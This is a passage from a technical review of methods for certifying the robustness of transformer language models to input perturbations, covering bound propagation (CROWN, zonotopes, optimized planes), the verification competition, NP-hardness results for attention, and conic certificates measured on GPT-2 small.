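Measurements show what trained models do to perturbations only at the inputs tested. Besides Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts examined OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They multiplied the Jacobians of successive blocks to track a small perturbation through the model, then computed the product's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of its strength. The effective rank was 6.7 out of 4,096 in Llama and 5.9 in Gemma. In OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterward, so training itself concentrates perturbations in few directions.

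A network can have a low effective rank and still amplify perturbations, because multiplying a matrix by 1,000 leaves its effective rank unchanged. For example, a network that shrinks perturbations in most directions to nearly zero but greatly amplifies them in seven has a low effective rank and would be easy to attack.

Eigenvalues can mislead in a similar way. The matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 10\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

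has only the eigenvalue 0.5, which suggests that it halves perturbations. But it turns the vector $(0,1)$ into $(10, 0.5)$, and the perturbation is still about ten times its original size after the second step. Only after ten steps has it shrunk to about a fifth. Matrices with this behaviour are non-normal, meaning that their eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other. Fernando and Guitchounts found strong non-normality in trained models, especially in the early blocks. When they removed the non-normal part of every Jacobian in Llama and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. Putting it back also raised the overall size of the product by several orders of magnitude, so much of the amplification in these linearized models would be invisible to anyone who looked only at eigenvalues.

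The same example limits what a Lyapunov exponent can prove. This exponent is the average growth rate per step in the long run,

$$\lim_{D\to\infty}\frac1D\log\|J_D\cdots J_1\|,$$

and for the matrix $A$ it is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, despite the tenfold growth at the start. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the early growth may be all that matters. Katende also points out that an exponent of zero or less rules out exponential growth but doesn't imply any fixed bound, because a perturbation that grows in proportion to depth has an exponent of zero. At finite depth, small positive exponents are hard to interpret too. A rate of 0.1 per layer adds up to a factor of about 25 over 32 layers.

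The measured Jacobians also leave out the steepest part of attention, the movement of attention from one token to another. Fernando and Guitchounts took the residual stream at the last token of each text and passed it through each block as a text of one token. With only one token, all of the attention goes to that token regardless of its scores, so the attention weight never changes. A perturbation in a text of many tokens could grow much more.

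Averaging also hides growth. If a block multiplies perturbations by 3 at one input and by $-3$ at another, its mean Jacobian is zero. Computing the exact Jacobian at each input avoids this problem, but each Jacobian still describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood. In the attention head with tokens $(0, 10, -10)$, the slope at the first token is 67, but it drops to about 0.009 if that token is at 1 instead of 0. Measuring the slope only at 1 would miss the steep stretch one unit away, which a certificate has to account for if its perturbation set includes 0.

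Theorems about clustering don't by themselves provide the missing contraction, because they concern the distances between tokens of the same input. Robustness depends on the distance between the outputs for two different inputs, which need not shrink when the tokens cluster. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, by Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, models tokens as particles on a sphere that attract each other through attention, and proves that under suitable conditions they all converge to one point as depth goes to infinity. But in the simplest version of the model, where all weight matrices are the identity, rotating every token by some angle rotates the final cluster by the same angle, so the perturbation keeps its full size.

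## Certifying one input by propagating bounds

To certify a single input, the user fixes a sentence and a radius $\epsilon$, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the margin stays positive throughout the perturbation set, typically a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the embedding of one word. A global Lipschitz constant has to hold for every possible input, but this proof has to cover only the activations that perturbations in the set can produce. Those activations are bounded, so the proof doesn't require attention to have a global Lipschitz constant, which it lacks.

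Each proof holds for only one sentence, and each radius needs its own run. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) find the certified radius by starting at 0.01, doubling it until the proof fails, and then bisecting.

### Interval bounds

The simplest verifier computes a range for each number in the network. An affine layer $x \mapsto Ax+b$ turns ranges with centres $c$ and half-widths $r$ into ranges with centres $Ac+b$ and half-widths $|A|r$, where $|A|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $A$. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) notes that no smaller ranges contain every possible output. For an increasing function such as ReLU or the exponential, the verifier applies the function to both ends of the range.

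Each box is the tightest possible for its own layer, but it doesn't record how the values depend on each other. For the residual step $x - x/2$, interval bounds give a range 1.5 times as wide as the original, although the true range is half as wide. The rule $1+L$ gives the same factor of 1.5.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep track of how each number in the network depends on the input. For each number, the verifier finds one linear function of the input that is never above it and one that is never below it. CROWN, a method from 2018, did this for simpler networks, and Shi and colleagues extended it to transformers.

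Affine layers do not loosen the bounds by themselves. To compute a lower bound, the verifier substitutes the bounds of one layer into the next, using the lower bound where a coefficient is positive and the upper bound where it is negative. It does the reverse for an upper bound. A ReLU whose input range $[l,u]$ includes zero does loosen the bounds. Its upper bound is the straight line between its values at $l$ and $u$, and its lower bound can be any line $\alpha x$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

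At the end, the verifier has a linear lower bound $a^\top x + b$ on the margin. Its smallest value in a Euclidean ball around the original input $x_0$ is

$$a^\top x_0 + b - \epsilon\,\|a\|.$$

If $a = (3,4)$ and the bound equals 1 at $x_0$, a radius of 0.1 leaves a margin of at least 0.5. The values of $a$ and $b$ are valid only for this ball, although the formula looks like a Lipschitz bound with a constant of 5. A larger ball loosens the relaxations and changes $a$ and $b$, so the verifier has to search for the radius.

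The order of substitution also affects how tight the bounds are and how long they take to compute. Working backward from the margin lets terms cancel before the verifier takes any worst case, but this is slow in attention layers because every position depends on every other. Shi and colleagues therefore work forward inside attention layers and backward elsewhere. On small Yelp classifiers, the fully backward method certified an average Euclidean radius of 0.947 in 140 seconds, the fully forward method 0.599 in 12 seconds, and the combination 0.946 in 26 seconds.

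### The query-key product

An attention score is a sum of products $qk$ in which both factors are uncertain. The verifier bounds each product by a plane above it and a plane below it. Suppose $q$ lies in $[1,2]$ and $k$ in $[-1,1]$. Two upper planes are

$$q+k-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -q+2k+2.$$

The first plane exceeds $qk$ by $(q-1)(1-k)$ and the second by $(2-q)(k+1)$. Neither expression is negative anywhere in the box, so both planes are valid upper bounds. At $q=1$, $k=1$, the first plane is exact and the second is too high by 2. At $q=2$, $k=-1$, the second is exact and the first is too high by 2. At the centre of the box, both planes give 0.5, where the product is 0.

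Shi and colleagues always use the first plane. They proved that no other plane has a smaller average gap over the box, but the second plane has the same average gap, 0.5 in this example. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that every blend of the two planes also has this average gap. The average gap therefore can't be used to choose between blends, even though the choice can change the certificate a great deal.

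For example, let the input be a single number $t$ between $-1$ and $1$, with $q = 1.5 + 0.5t$ and $k = -t$, and let the residual stream add $2t$ to the product $qk$. The output is then $0.5t - 0.5t^2$. A blend weights the first plane by $1-\alpha$ and the second by $\alpha$.

| Method | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 |
| First plane | 2 |
| Second plane | 1 |
| Best blend ($\alpha = 0.75$) | 0.5 |
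| True maximum | 0.125 |

The best blend gives a tighter bound than either plane because its slope cancels the $2t$ from the residual stream. If the later layer were different, a different blend would be best, so no fixed rule can be best for every task.

### Softmax, values and normalization

Shi and colleagues split the softmax into an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bound each in turn. The exponential curves upward, so a straight line between its endpoints bounds it from above and a tangent bounds it from below. The tangent must stay positive because a later step divides by the sum of the exponentials. For a score between $-3$ and $3$, the tangent point can therefore be no higher than about $-2$. With the tangent there, the lower bound at a score of $3$ is only 0.8, while the exponential is 20.

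Splitting the softmax into separate steps also loses the fact that each numerator appears in its own denominator. If two scores both lie between $-1$ and $1$, neither token can get more than 88% of the attention, but interval bounds on the separate steps allow up to 369%. Linear bounds preserve part of the dependence between numerator and denominator, but lose some at each step.

The head then multiplies the attention weights by the values, and the verifier bounds this product with the same kind of planes it used for queries and keys. The bounds may not preserve the constraint that the weights sum to one. If two weights both lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and both values are 10, the output is exactly 10, but treating the weights' ranges separately allows anything from 8 to 12.

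Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization because it made the bounds too loose. When the range of an entry's deviation from the mean includes zero, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. If this happens to many entries, the computed bounds allow a standard deviation close to zero and therefore a huge output. In a one-layer Yelp model with standard normalization, the average certified radius was 0.13% of the distance to the nearest word that flips the label. Without the division it was 48%, and accuracy was nearly the same (91.5% compared with 91.7%). The certificates therefore apply to a transformer simplified for verification. Liu and colleagues also left out the division in the eight classifiers they trained.

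Even loose radii can provide information about the model. When Shi and colleagues ranked the words in film reviews by certified radius, relative to the length of each word's embedding, the words with the smallest radii tended to have strong sentiment. The words with the largest radii had an average sentiment strength of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.40 for the words that a gradient-based ranking put last.

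### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another way to track numbers that move together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as a centre plus a set of directions, called generators, each scaled by any factor between $-1$ and $1$. Two numbers that share a generator move together, so a zonotope handles $x - x/2$ and every affine layer exactly.

Nonlinear steps add new generators. In the example with $t$, the product is $-1.5t-0.5t^2$. Since $t^2$ lies between 0 and 1, the verifier can replace $-0.5t^2$ by $-0.25$ plus a new generator of size 0.25. With the $2t$ from the residual stream, the upper bound is 0.5, the same as for the best blend of planes and without a search. (Polynomial zonotopes keep the square itself.)

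The number of generators grows quickly in a deep network. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), practitioners use heuristics to remove some of them along the way. DeepT (Bonaert et al., 2021) adapted zonotopes to transformers. It reduces the number of generators and uses the fact that attention weights sum to one.

### How the radius shrinks with depth

The deepest text classifiers in this line of work have 12 layers. In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained models of several depths and widths, again without the division in layer normalization, and ran the older verifiers on them. The table gives average certified radii in the Euclidean norm for a change to one word. SST is a collection of film reviews, and width is the number of entries in the residual stream at each position.

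| Layers | Shi and colleagues, SST, width 512 | Shi and colleagues, Yelp, width 128 | DeepT, Yelp, width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.194 |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.0056 | 0.088 |
| 12 | 0.0090 | not reported | 0.025 |

The 12-layer model of width 512 has roughly 14 million weights outside its embeddings, about a sixth as many as GPT-2 small. Its certified radius of 0.0090 covers small numerical disturbances but probably not the replacement of one word with another. In the SST models of Shi and colleagues, the nearest word that flipped the label was about 0.6 away.

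On Yelp, DeepT performed much better in deeper models. At six layers, its radius was about 16 times larger, though it took about twice as long. Huang and colleagues, however, describe DeepT as faster than backward propagation but no tighter. They may mean the fully backward method, which Zhang and colleagues did not run.

### A tighter softmax that isn't sound

Zhang and colleagues built GaLileo to avoid splitting the softmax. A token's attention weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so its smallest and largest values lie at known corners of the box of scores. GaLileo starts its lower plane at the corner with the smallest weight and chooses the slope for each score by varying only that score. This takes about as long as the method of Shi and colleagues, and the reported radii are larger in every model, by a factor of up to 2.9 in the main results. The 12-layer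 radius rises from 0.0090 to 0.011.

But the published formula is not sound. Suppose there are two tokens, with the first score between 0 and 1 and the second between $-1$ and 0. When both scores are 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.5. Raising its score to 1 increases the weight to 0.731, and so does lowering the other score to $-1$. For both changes together, GaLileo's lower plane adds the two gains and gives at least 0.962, which is above the true weight of 0.881 because the softmax flattens out as the weight approaches 1. The proof makes the same mistake by treating the effect of changing one score as if all the others were still at their starting values.

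Unless the code uses a different formula, GaLileo's radii are not certificates, although some or all of them may still be below the true radius. The same doubt applies to its results for up to five changed words and for small vision transformers. The table above contains only results from the older methods, so it isn't affected.

### Choosing the planes by optimization

Two papers from 2026 improve the query-key product by choosing the blend of planes separately for each product and each task. Liu and colleagues call their method BuFFeT. The lower of the two upper planes is the better bound at every point, but it has a kink, so it is no longer linear. Liu and colleagues write it with a ReLU:

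$$\min(U_1,U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2).$$

Replacing the ReLU by its lower bound $\alpha(U_1-U_2)$ gives the blend $(1-\alpha)U_1+\alpha U_2$. The bound is sound for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a poor choice only loosens it. An optimizer can therefore adjust all the $\alpha$ values to raise the certified margin, using gradients as in neural network training but keeping the model's weights fixed.

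A faster version of BuFFeT replaces the optimizer with a rule that picks one of the two planes according to whether $U_1-U_2$ extends further above or below zero. But under the published formulas, $U_1-U_2$ always extends equally far in both directions (from $-2$ to $2$ in the example), so the rule always results in a tie. The faster version still produced larger radii than the baseline on many tasks, so the code must break ties or compute the range in a way that the formulas don't show.

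Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten models with 140 tasks each. Eight were classifiers of width 512 with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. The perturbation set contained every change to one word's embedding whose absolute values summed to at most a given radius. On a single task, the optimized version certified radii up to 3.6 times larger than the method of Shi and colleagues at six layers, and up to 2.7 times larger for TinyBERT. The two methods differed little at one layer. The paper plots the radii but doesn't list them.

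On the six-layer SST model, the optimizer took an average of 974 seconds to find one radius, compared with 11 for the baseline. It may be slow partly because it starts from random blends. In one example, it needed about 600 steps to match the baseline's margin. In a smaller test by Liu and colleagues, on a three-layer model at a fixed radius, optimizing the planes raised the certified margin by 0.5%, while an improved softmax bound from earlier work raised it by 1.2%.

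Huang and colleagues optimize the same blends but start close to the plane that Shi and colleagues use. In three-layer models of width 256, the average Euclidean radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. A query at one radius took up to 100 seconds instead of 21, and finding a radius took about 15 queries. They also tried planes tangent to a curved bound on the product, but these usually did worse than the blends.

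Huang and colleagues separately measured the computed ranges at each of the six products in a three-layer model, using a fixed radius of 0.3, which is larger than any of the methods could certify on average. Optimized planes gave narrower ranges, and the advantage grew with depth. This fits the larger gains that Liu and colleagues found in deeper models, but narrower ranges at that radius don't certify a decision.

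### Splitting the problem

Branch-and-bound improves a certificate by splitting the perturbation set or the range of some internal number into parts. The verifier bounds each part separately and uses the worst bound. In the example with $t$, the best blend gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the whole range from $-1$ to $1$. Splitting at $t=0$ gives 0 for the negative half and 0.25 for the positive half, because the boxes for $q$ and $k$ are smaller and the planes fit more closely. Splitting the positive half again at 0.5 lowers its bound to 0.125, the true maximum.

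Three pieces are enough here because there is only one input number and one product. In general, each round of splitting can double the number of pieces, so 20 rounds may leave about a million. A transformer also has many more products to choose from. With 32 tokens and a width of 256, one attention layer has about 262,000 query-key products and as many products of attention weights and values.

### Exact verification with a different softmax

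An exact verifier finds the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, so its gap is zero. For ReLU networks, a common approach is mixed-integer programming. Each ReLU gets a binary variable that records whether its input is above or below zero, and once these variables are fixed, the network is linear. A solver searches through the combinations of values and uses bounds to discard most of them. Such programs can't represent the exponential in the softmax exactly.

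*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) replaces the softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear. With two tokens, a token whose score exceeds the other's by $t$ gets a weight of $(1+t)/2$ when $t$ is between $-1$ and $1$. Outside that range, the higher-scoring token gets all the attention. The query-key and weight-value products remain in the optimization program as quadratic constraints.

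Their model uses 14 measurements from each of ten time steps to predict whether a car is about to leave its lane. It has one layer and about 1,600 neurons, and its normalization also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Even when only the last time step could be perturbed, the program had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. On five test inputs, two shortcuts cut the average time from 39 minutes to under 4, but in a larger test some inputs still took more than an hour.

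When the answers are exact, a difference in radius comes from the models rather than from loose bounds. Such comparisons are rare, but Liao and colleagues made one on a single small task, testing five of these transformers and five ordinary networks of similar size on 20 inputs each. The ordinary networks kept their answer on all 100 inputs for every change of total size up to 0.01. The transformers did so on 69, although they were slightly more accurate.

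### The verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest annual contest between verifiers, held in July 2026. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN that supports transformers, placed first among 13 tools. It optimizes its linear bounds by gradient ascent and then applies branch-and-bound, with an extension called GenBaB for nonlinear functions other than ReLU. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

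The benchmarks still include vit_2023, a set of vision transformers. The time limits favour small networks. The tasks in one benchmark may take at most six hours in total, which is an average of 3.6 minutes each for 100 tasks. BuFFeT's optimized version needed about 16 minutes to find one radius for a six-layer SST classifier, although a competition task usually requires only checking a given radius.

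The scoring penalizes unsound tools. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. One entrant, ACT, also runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it computed, which could catch an error like the one in GaLileo's formula. Since 2026, a claimed counterexample can count against another tool's proof only if it violates the property without any numerical tolerance. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

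## Why attention is hard to certify exactly and how loose the bounds are

Verifiers that propagate bounds have no proven limit on how far their bounds can be from the exact worst case. Ataei proves such a limit for certificates of a single attention head. The paper determines when a program can compute the head's exact worst case, then measures how far several bounds exceed it in GPT-2 small.

The head has fixed weights, and each token it reads may vary within its own set, such as a ball or a box (a separate range for every coordinate). The certificate has to bound the head's output along one chosen direction. If token $j$ gets the score $s_j$ and its value has the component $h_j$ in that direction, this output is

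$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

and the worst case is the largest $\varphi$ that any allowed choice of tokens produces.

### Cases with an exact answer

The problem is easy if the token at the reading position stays fixed. The query is then fixed too, so each score and each value depends on only one token. The output exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda) > 0.$$

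A program can maximize each term separately, add the maxima, and adjust $\lambda$ by bisection until the sum is zero. That $\lambda$ is the exact worst case because no two terms share a token, so one input can attain all the maxima at once.

The method also handles lists of replacement words. Suppose a fixed token has score 0 and value 0. The first word can be replaced by a candidate with score 0 and value 2 or one with score 1 and value 1. The second can be replaced by a candidate with score 0 and value 1 or one with score 1 and value 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$ the fixed token contributes $-1$, the first word at most 1 and the second at most 0. The sum is zero, so the largest possible output is exactly 1. With 20 words and ten candidates for each, there are $10^{20}$ possible sentences, but the program still computes only 200 terms for each $\lambda$. If the query token also has candidates, the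 program repeats the calculation for each one.

When words are replaced, this result applies directly only to the first layer, where a new word changes only the vector at its own position. After that layer's attention, one replaced word can change the residual stream at every later position, so the token vectors no longer vary independently.

### Two tokens are enough for NP-hardness

When the query and a key vary together, their score is a product of two unknowns. Ataei proves that finding the worst case is then NP-hard, even with only two tokens, each confined to a box, and fixed value vectors. An algorithm that solved every such case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) could be used to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, in polynomial time.

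The proof turns maximum cut, a known hard problem, into an attention head. The task is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Noga Alon and Assaf Naor showed how to write this as a matrix $Q$ with one column per vertex and two rows per edge. One row has $1$ and $-1$ in the columns of the edge's endpoints, and the other has the signs reversed.

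The key token carries a vector $u'$ that marks each vertex with $1$ or $-1$ according to its group. Each edge has two entries in $Qu'$, which are $2$ and $-2$ if the edge runs between the groups (a cut edge) and zero otherwise. The query token carries a vector $u$ with a sign for every row of $Q$. With the right signs, each cut edge adds 4 to $u^\top Q u'$, so the largest value of this product is four times the maximum cut. Allowing coordinates between $-1$ and $1$ doesn't change this maximum, because it always occurs at a corner of the boxes.

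The head's weights make the first token's score $u^\top Qu'/T$, where $T$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $Q$. The second token's score is 0, and the two tokens' values are 1 and 0, so the output is $1/(1+e^{-u^\top Qu'/T})$, which rises with the first token's score. For a triangle, $T$ is 12 and the best cut contains two of the three edges, so the largest score is $8/12$ and the largest output is 0.661. If a cut could contain all three edges, the output would reach 0.731. A verifier that certified an upper bound of 0.7 would therefore prove that no cut contains all three edges.

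Approximate answers can be hard to compute too. Suppose the score between the two tokens can vary over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee, for every such head, an upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most 1/200 of the output's range. Such a method would approximate maximum cut more closely than a factor of 16/17, which Johan Håstad proved is NP-hard. The theorem does not rule out certificates with an error of 1% of the range, which would be excellent by current standards.

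The largest score alone is harder to bound. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within a factor of 1.67 for every pair of tokens in boxes. Ataei derives this from the unique games conjecture. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI has since proved that conjecture, so the result now assumes only that P ≠ NP.

These theorems concern worst-case weights, and a trained head may be much easier to certify. They also rely on the corners of boxes. For two tokens in balls centred at zero, with fixed value vectors, the largest score is a singular value multiplied by the two radii. The complexity for balls is still open when there are more tokens or the value vectors vary.

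Parts of a transformer other than attention are also hard to certify. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that verifying a feedforward ReLU network is NP-complete even with at most four neurons per layer. With six neurons per layer, the same holds for smooth activations such as GELU, even if the verifier may give either answer in cases within a small tolerance.

### Exact Lipschitz constants

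The matrix $Q$ also shows that exact Lipschitz constants can be NP-hard to compute. Consider the function

$$f(x) = \sum_i |(Qx)_i|,$$

which is a two-layer ReLU network because $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. Measure input changes by the largest change in any coordinate. Moving from zero to a vector of signs is a step of size 1, and it changes $f$ by up to four times the maximum cut. No other pair of inputs gives a larger ratio, because $|f(x)-f(y)|$ is at most $\sum_i|(Q(x-y))_i|$. The Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly four times the maximum cut.

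The difficulty of computing a Lipschitz constant exactly depends on the norm, even for a linear map $x \mapsto Qx$. The constant is easy to compute in the Euclidean norm, but computing it is NP-hard when inputs are measured by their largest absolute coordinate and outputs by the sum of the absolute values of their coordinates.

### What the hardness results assume

All these results assume that P ≠ NP, which was still an open question in November 2026 (Fortnow, 2026, *Another Step Towards Optiland*). If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves every case, but exact certification doesn't necessarily take exponential time.

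Claims of exponential time usually rested on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula with three variables in each clause. The hypothesis was that for some $c>0$, every algorithm for $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the new running time for $m$ clauses as

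$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published a separate refutation.

NP-hardness is therefore no longer evidence that exact certification takes exponential time. Fortnow points out that the lower bounds derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but an exponential lower bound is false for the heads in the proof above. One can write "some cut contains at least $k$ edges" as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to the total number of vertices and edges. The tokens in the proof have about two coordinates per edge and one per vertex, so the new algorithm solves exact certification for these heads in time subexponential in the token dimension.

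This has no practical benefit for verifiers. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the standard method for solving such problems.

### First-order and second-order accuracy

Since exact answers can't be computed efficiently in general, Ataei asks how a certificate's gap, the amount by which it overestimates the worst case, shrinks with the perturbation radius $\rho$. A certificate is first-order accurate if its gap is at most a constant times $\rho$, and second-order accurate if the gap is at most a constant times $\rho^2$. The output moves by an amount proportional to $\rho$, so a first-order certificate's gap can remain a fixed share of that movement however small the perturbation is, while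 a second-order certificate's share shrinks to zero.

Suppose one token has score $t/2$ and value $-2t$, where $t$ lies between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, and another has score 0 and value $-1$. The first token's value is highest at $t=-\rho$, but its attention weight is highest at $t=\rho$. A bound that uses only the two ranges combines the highest value with the highest weight, although no $t$ produces both.

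| $\rho$ | True maximum | Bound from ranges | Gap as a share of the output's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.4150 | −0.3850 | 17% |
| 0.01 | −0.4913 | −0.4887 | 15% |

As $\rho$ shrinks further, the share approaches one seventh. No bound that uses only the ranges of the scores and values can be tighter on this example, because another head with the same ranges reaches the higher number.

One of Ataei's two certificates is of this kind. It greedily moves attention weight from tokens with low values to tokens with high values to find the worst attention pattern that the score ranges allow. Given those ranges, it takes 1.4 seconds for a million tokens. It becomes nearly exact when one token is certain to dominate the attention.

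### The conic relaxation

Second-order accuracy requires a relaxation that keeps track of which attention weight multiplies which value. Ataei's second certificate does this with conic programming, which maximizes a linear function over a convex set built from a few standard shapes. The certificate treats every product of two unknowns as a new variable, including each attention weight times the perturbation of its token, so the scores and the output are linear in the variables.

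A matrix containing all the products links the new variables to the old ones. For any real input, this matrix is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank one. The relaxation keeps the semidefinite constraint and drops the rank constraint, which isn't convex.

In the softmax, each attention weight is $a_j = e^{t_j}$, where $t_j$ is the score minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The region $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ is convex and can be represented exactly with an exponential cone. The region $a_j \le e^{t_j}$ is not convex, so the relaxation replaces the curve with the straight line between its endpoints. If $t_j$ has a range of width $w$, the line exceeds the curve by at most $w^2/8$ times the largest possible weight. The exact maximum excess, relative to that weight, is 0.12% for $w=0.1$, 8% for $w=1$ and 41% for $w=4$.

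Only some of this excess weight loosens the certificate. Attention weights sum to one, so extra weight on one token leaves less for the others, and it raises the bound only if that token's value is above the average output. In GPT-2, much of the excess falls on tokens with low values, where it doesn't raise the bound.

Ataei proves that the conic certificate has second-order accuracy. The constants depend on the text's length and the token dimension only through the norms of tokens and weight matrices and the spread of the values. In the example with $t$, the certificate gives the exact maximum up to the solver's precision. In another example, where one token varies in a disc, the certificate's gap is proportional to $\rho^2$, so no analysis could prove a higher order for this relaxation.

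### Adding up maxima that no single input attains

CROWN and the other methods based on linear bounds relax one operation at a time. They assume the worst case for each operation's own inputs and add these worst cases together, even when no single input to the model produces them all.

The product $qk$ from the previous section, with $q = 1.5+0.5t$ and $k=-t$, shows where the looseness comes from. At opposite corners of the box for $q$ and $k$, the product is 2 and $-1$. A plane that lies above the product at both corners must be at least their average, 0.5, at the centre, where the product is 0. So even the best blend of planes could not bring the bound on the output below 0.5.

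With many operations, the losses add up. The variance inside layer normalization is an extreme case. If a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\rho$ changes a vector with $d$ entries, the variance changes by a linear term, which linear bounds handle exactly, plus

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d y_i^2, \qquad y_i = \delta_i - \frac1d\sum_k\delta_k.$$

Subtracting the mean never makes a vector longer, so the squares add up to at most $\rho^2$, and the true maximum of this term is $\rho^2/d$. A single $y_i$, however, can reach $\omega = \rho\sqrt{1-1/d}$ if $\delta$ points in the right direction. A straight line above $y_i^2$ on the range from $-\omega$ to $\omega$ must be at least $\omega^2$ at both ends, and therefore also in the middle. At $\delta=0$ all $d$ entries are in the middle of their ranges, so the bound is at least

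$$\frac{d\,\omega^2}{d} = \frac{(d-1)\rho^2}{d}.$$

The bound on the quadratic term is $d-1$ times the true maximum, a factor of 767 in GPT-2 small. If a token's entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and the perturbation is a tenth as long as the token, the quadratic term can add at most 0.01 to the variance, but the bound allows 7.67. Changing the slopes of the lines doesn't help, because the argument depends only on their height in the middle.

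In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Hadi Salman and colleagues described an earlier limit on how tight a method can be if it relaxes a network one neuron at a time. Ataei presents the new result as a second-order counterpart that also covers products and smooth functions. The result compares a sum of separate maxima with the maximum of the sum, both of which can be computed from the network's derivatives. For a network of several layers, its prediction holds only in the limit of small perturbations, so it doesn't rule out the larger gains that Liu and colleagues got from optimized planes in deeper models.

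### How loose the bounds are in GPT-2

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short sentences. Each normalized token vector could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of the vector's length. The chosen direction was that of the head's original output. The table gives median gaps when the head reads from the fifth token and so attends to five tokens. Each gap is a share of the range over which the perturbation can move the output.

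| Query | Radius | Interval bounds | CROWN | Greedy certificate | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 5.7 | 0.020 | 0.172 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 2% | 16.8 | 0.255 | 0.215 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.205 | 0.0093 |
| Varying | 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.233 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 0.269 | 0.098 |

When the query is fixed, the bound is compared with the exact worst case. A local search also found that worst case for every head, so the whole gap comes from the relaxation. When the query varies, the bound is compared with the largest output that a search found.

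CROWN's gap is typically 4 to 5 times as large as the conic certificate's when the query is fixed. When the query varies, the ratio rises from about 8 at a radius of 0.1% to 22 at 1%. At 1%, CROWN overestimates the worst case by more than twice the output's range, and even the greedy certificate is tighter. Optimizing CROWN's slopes reduced its gap by about a fifth, and running the optimizer longer made almost no further difference. CROWN is much faster, though, taking 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per bound compared with about 22 seconds for the conic certificate with a varying query.

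The conic certificate's second-order regime ends at a radius of about 0.4% of a token's length. Beyond that, the range of some $t_j$ is usually wider than 1, and the straight line in the relaxation no longer fits closely. At a radius of 1%, the median width is 2.65, so the upper end of the certified range for one token's attention is 14 times the lower end.

Splitting the score ranges, as in branch-and-bound, tightens the certificate. With 24 conic programs per head, the median relative gap at a radius of 1% fell from 0.087 to 0.020 on one of the sentences.

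The heads themselves are also sensitive. Ataei reports the median gap relative to both the output's range and the spread of the values the head reads. The ratio of these two figures suggests that moving every token by 1% of its length can move the output over roughly a fifth of the spread of those values. A tighter method can remove the looseness of the bounds but not this sensitivity.

Ataei also linearized a whole block of GPT-2 and bounded the remainder, the part of the block's behaviour that the linear approximation misses. The calculation tracked how perturbing one token affects what a head in the next block reads. The theory uses only derivatives to predict how much a method that relaxes one operation at a time will overestimate the remainder. Across 132 cases, the predicted overestimate ranged from a factor of 33 to a factor of 722, with a median of 140. For radii up to 0.1%, CROWN's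 measured overestimate was 1.26 to 2.34 times the prediction.

For small perturbations, the linear part accounts for most of the output's movement, so a remainder bound that is 140 times too large loosens the output bound by much less than that. If the true remainder is 0.1% of the movement, the loose bound adds about 14%. But the remainder grows with the square of the radius, so at ten times the radius it would be about 1% of the movement, and the same looseness would add about 140%. Looser ranges after one block also loosen the relaxations in the next, which is probably one reason certified radii shrink rapidly with depth.

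### Certificates from inexact solvers

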